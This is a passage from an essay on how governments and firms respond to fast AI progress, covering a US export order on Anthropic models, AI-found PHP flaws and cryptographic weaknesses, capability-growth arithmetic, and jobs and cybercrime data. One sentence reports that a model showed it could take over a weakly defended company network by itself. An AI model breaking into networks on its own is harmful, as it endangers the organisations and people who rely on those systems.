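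Anthropic switched both models off for everyone the same day. The law firm Greenberg Traurig notes that the company did so instead of trying to sort its customers by nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. According to Fortune (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his officials had spent the two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

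In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026) reports that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. Word leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would act before website owners could update. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left unprotected, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) found no sign of mass attacks.

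The encryption case began on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public, but decided to switch their own systems to newer US encryption standards earlier than planned, in the first half of 2027. They say the weaknesses do not affect those standards, which were designed to resist quantum computers.

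The two companies can move within months only because the US standards agency, NIST, started years ago. It called for designs in December 2016 and published the first finished standards in August 2024, almost eight years later. If NIST had waited for the December findings, the companies would have had no finished standards to switch to. This was partly luck, because NIST was preparing for quantum computers, not AI. But it is the best example so far of a slow institution making a fast response possible by starting early.

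### What the delays mean for capability

If capability doubles every d months, a delay of L months multiplies it by 2^(L/d). McGuire cites two studies that put the doubling time since 2024 at about four months. The EU postponed its rules on hiring, credit and exams by 16 months, so at that rate the length of task that AI can do would grow

2^(16/4) = 16-fold

during the postponement alone. At the older doubling time of seven months, it would grow about fivefold. Over the full 79 months from proposal to application, even the older rate gives a factor of about 2,500.

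The US order came three days (about 0.1 months) after release. If capability doubles every four months, it grew by less than 2% in that time (a factor of 2^(0.1/4)). But counting from release understates the response time, because Mythos Preview had already shown in April that models could take over a weakly defended company network by themselves. Counted from April, the response took about two months, and capability grew by about 41%.

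These factors don't measure how out of date a law becomes. A rule requiring employers to have a person oversee software that ranks job applicants makes about as much sense whether the model can work alone for one hour or sixteen. It becomes less adequate if AI agents write the advertisement, interview the candidates and negotiate the salary, and a manager approves the result at the end. Broad duties stay useful longer than technical thresholds, but companies need standards to know what the duties require, and the standards have been the slowest part of the AI Act.

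### Why emergency action is quicker

The US government acted quickly because it did not need a new law. An official used a power that Congress had granted years earlier, and only one company had to obey. PHP's developers could also act without a vote, and their fix harmed nobody who installed it. Passing a law takes longer because a legislature has to write rules for companies and situations it has not seen, hear from the people affected, and find a majority.

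Acting this quickly had drawbacks. The order set no public standard for Anthropic to meet, and other companies did not learn what would trigger a similar order. American customers also lost access to the models, although the government had meant to restrict only foreigners. Greenberg Traurig warns that a business may breach such controls if a foreign employee uses a restricted model, or if its software automatically sends requests to one. A company can't easily prepare for that when it doesn't know which model will be restricted next.

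An order to one company also works only while that company controls the model, because nobody can switch off a model that people have already downloaded. Just over half of CFR's respondents expected the ability to build frontier AI to spread to dozens of states and other groups by 2035. If they are right, a government that relies on emergency orders will be able to control a shrinking share of the models it worries about.

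Emergency measures cannot solve some problems. No government can retrain a million office workers in two weeks, and patching an AI system does not settle who should pay when it gives a patient bad advice. Emergency powers can limit a danger while legislators work on such problems, but they can also make it easier for legislators to delay that work.

### How far AI has spread

Several of these slow responses concern harms that depend on how much people use AI. By the expert panel's measure, AI assisted with about 4% of work in the United States in late 2024 and 5.7% a year later. At that pace, the share would double about every two years and grow about 2.9-fold, to roughly 16%, during a three-year legislative process. A legislature can cope with a 2.9-fold increase much more easily than with a 512-fold one. However, this trend rests on only two data points, and the revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic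 and xAI grew nearly fivefold in 2025, probably because people who already use AI, especially programmers, are using far more of it.

Many companies are still working out how to manage AI. *The secret truth is corporate America is moving too slow on AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents the views of Ryan McManus, who advises company boards. In a recent survey, 65% of directors called AI the top issue on their boards' agendas, but only 22% of S&P 500 companies and 6% of those in the broader Russell 3000 disclosed that their boards oversee it. The disclosure figures don't measure how much companies use AI, and some boards may oversee it without saying so.

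McManus blames a shortage of skilled people, together with caution and self-protection, and thinks most companies should speed up. He sells advice on AI, so he has an interest in that conclusion. His own example shows why companies hesitate. Ford installed 900 AI-assisted cameras and automated quality systems to replace veteran engineers. The systems did not work well enough, so Ford hired engineers back to train them. Ford has since returned to the top of a leading quality ranking.

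Programming has changed most, but even there much of the gain doesn't reach customers. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, described in MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. Someone still has to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it. A firm can remove some of these bottlenecks if it tries. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers whose employer had ordered them to double their output with AI. Code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

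National employment figures show little effect from AI so far. HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026) puts unemployment at 4.0%, which is low by historical standards, although hiring has stalled. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers usually lay off or dismiss well over a million people. Companies may not admit that AI was the reason for a layoff, or may blame it for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Goldman also estimates that data centres have raised construction employment by 319,000 jobs above its trend, but few of the graphic designers and call centre workers who lost their jobs will have moved into construction.

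US output per hour was 2.1% higher in the third quarter than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026). That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. There is little reason to expect a large effect from AI yet. If AI assists with 5.7% of work and makes that work 25% more productive, total productivity rises by about 1.4%. Spread over three years, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which ordinary fluctuations could easily hide.

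More worryingly, the International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) reports that pay and benefits made up 49.6% of national income in the third quarter, and that 2026 may be the first full year below half since records began in 1929. Many things affect that share, including high profits in industries that barely use AI. But if workers were slowly losing their economic importance, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, a falling share would be one of the first signs.

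### Whether slow adoption helps

All this could be good news. The jobs data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that AI affects society through adoption well, and a share of work that doubles every two years leaves governments time to reform training and benefits, though they still have to use it. CFR's respondents named job losses among their top concerns about slow institutions, but nothing in the employment figures yet forces a government to act. Slow adoption may therefore produce the same complacency that delayed the ban on fake nude images.

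Slow adoption can also be read as a weakness, because criminals can start using AI without going through a procurement process. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel argued that AI gives attackers the advantage, since defenders depend on old systems and on people who make mistakes. Cybercrime losses reported to the FBI rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to nearly $21 billion in 2025. The panel's median forecast for 2026 was $25 billion if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid.

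The losses so far do not suggest that attackers have exploited every improvement immediately. Losses doubled in about three years, while the length of task that AI could do grew many times over. Criminals also have to learn new tools, and they still need somewhere to send the money. But those figures end before the hacking models of 2026, and the PHP case shows how little time defenders may have in future. If administrators patch half of the remaining vulnerable servers each week, an attacker who needs four weeks to build a working attack will find about 6% of the original targets still open, while one who needs five days will find about 61%.

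PHP's defenders used AI first, which is why there was a fix to install. The weak point was the many website owners who had to install it. Average adoption figures are a poor guide to this kind of risk because attackers look for the slowest organisation. Governments could reasonably let companies adopt AI for office work at their own pace while still pressing them to install security updates automatically.

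Moving the internet to quantum-resistant encryption will test this on a larger scale. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have skilled engineers and modern systems, plan to finish by the middle of 2027. In 2022 the White House set a target of 2035 for the federal government. The Record reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that on 2 December 2026 the National Security Agency urged the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. Hospitals, water companies and small banks will have to switch too, often on equipment they had expected to keep for another ten years.
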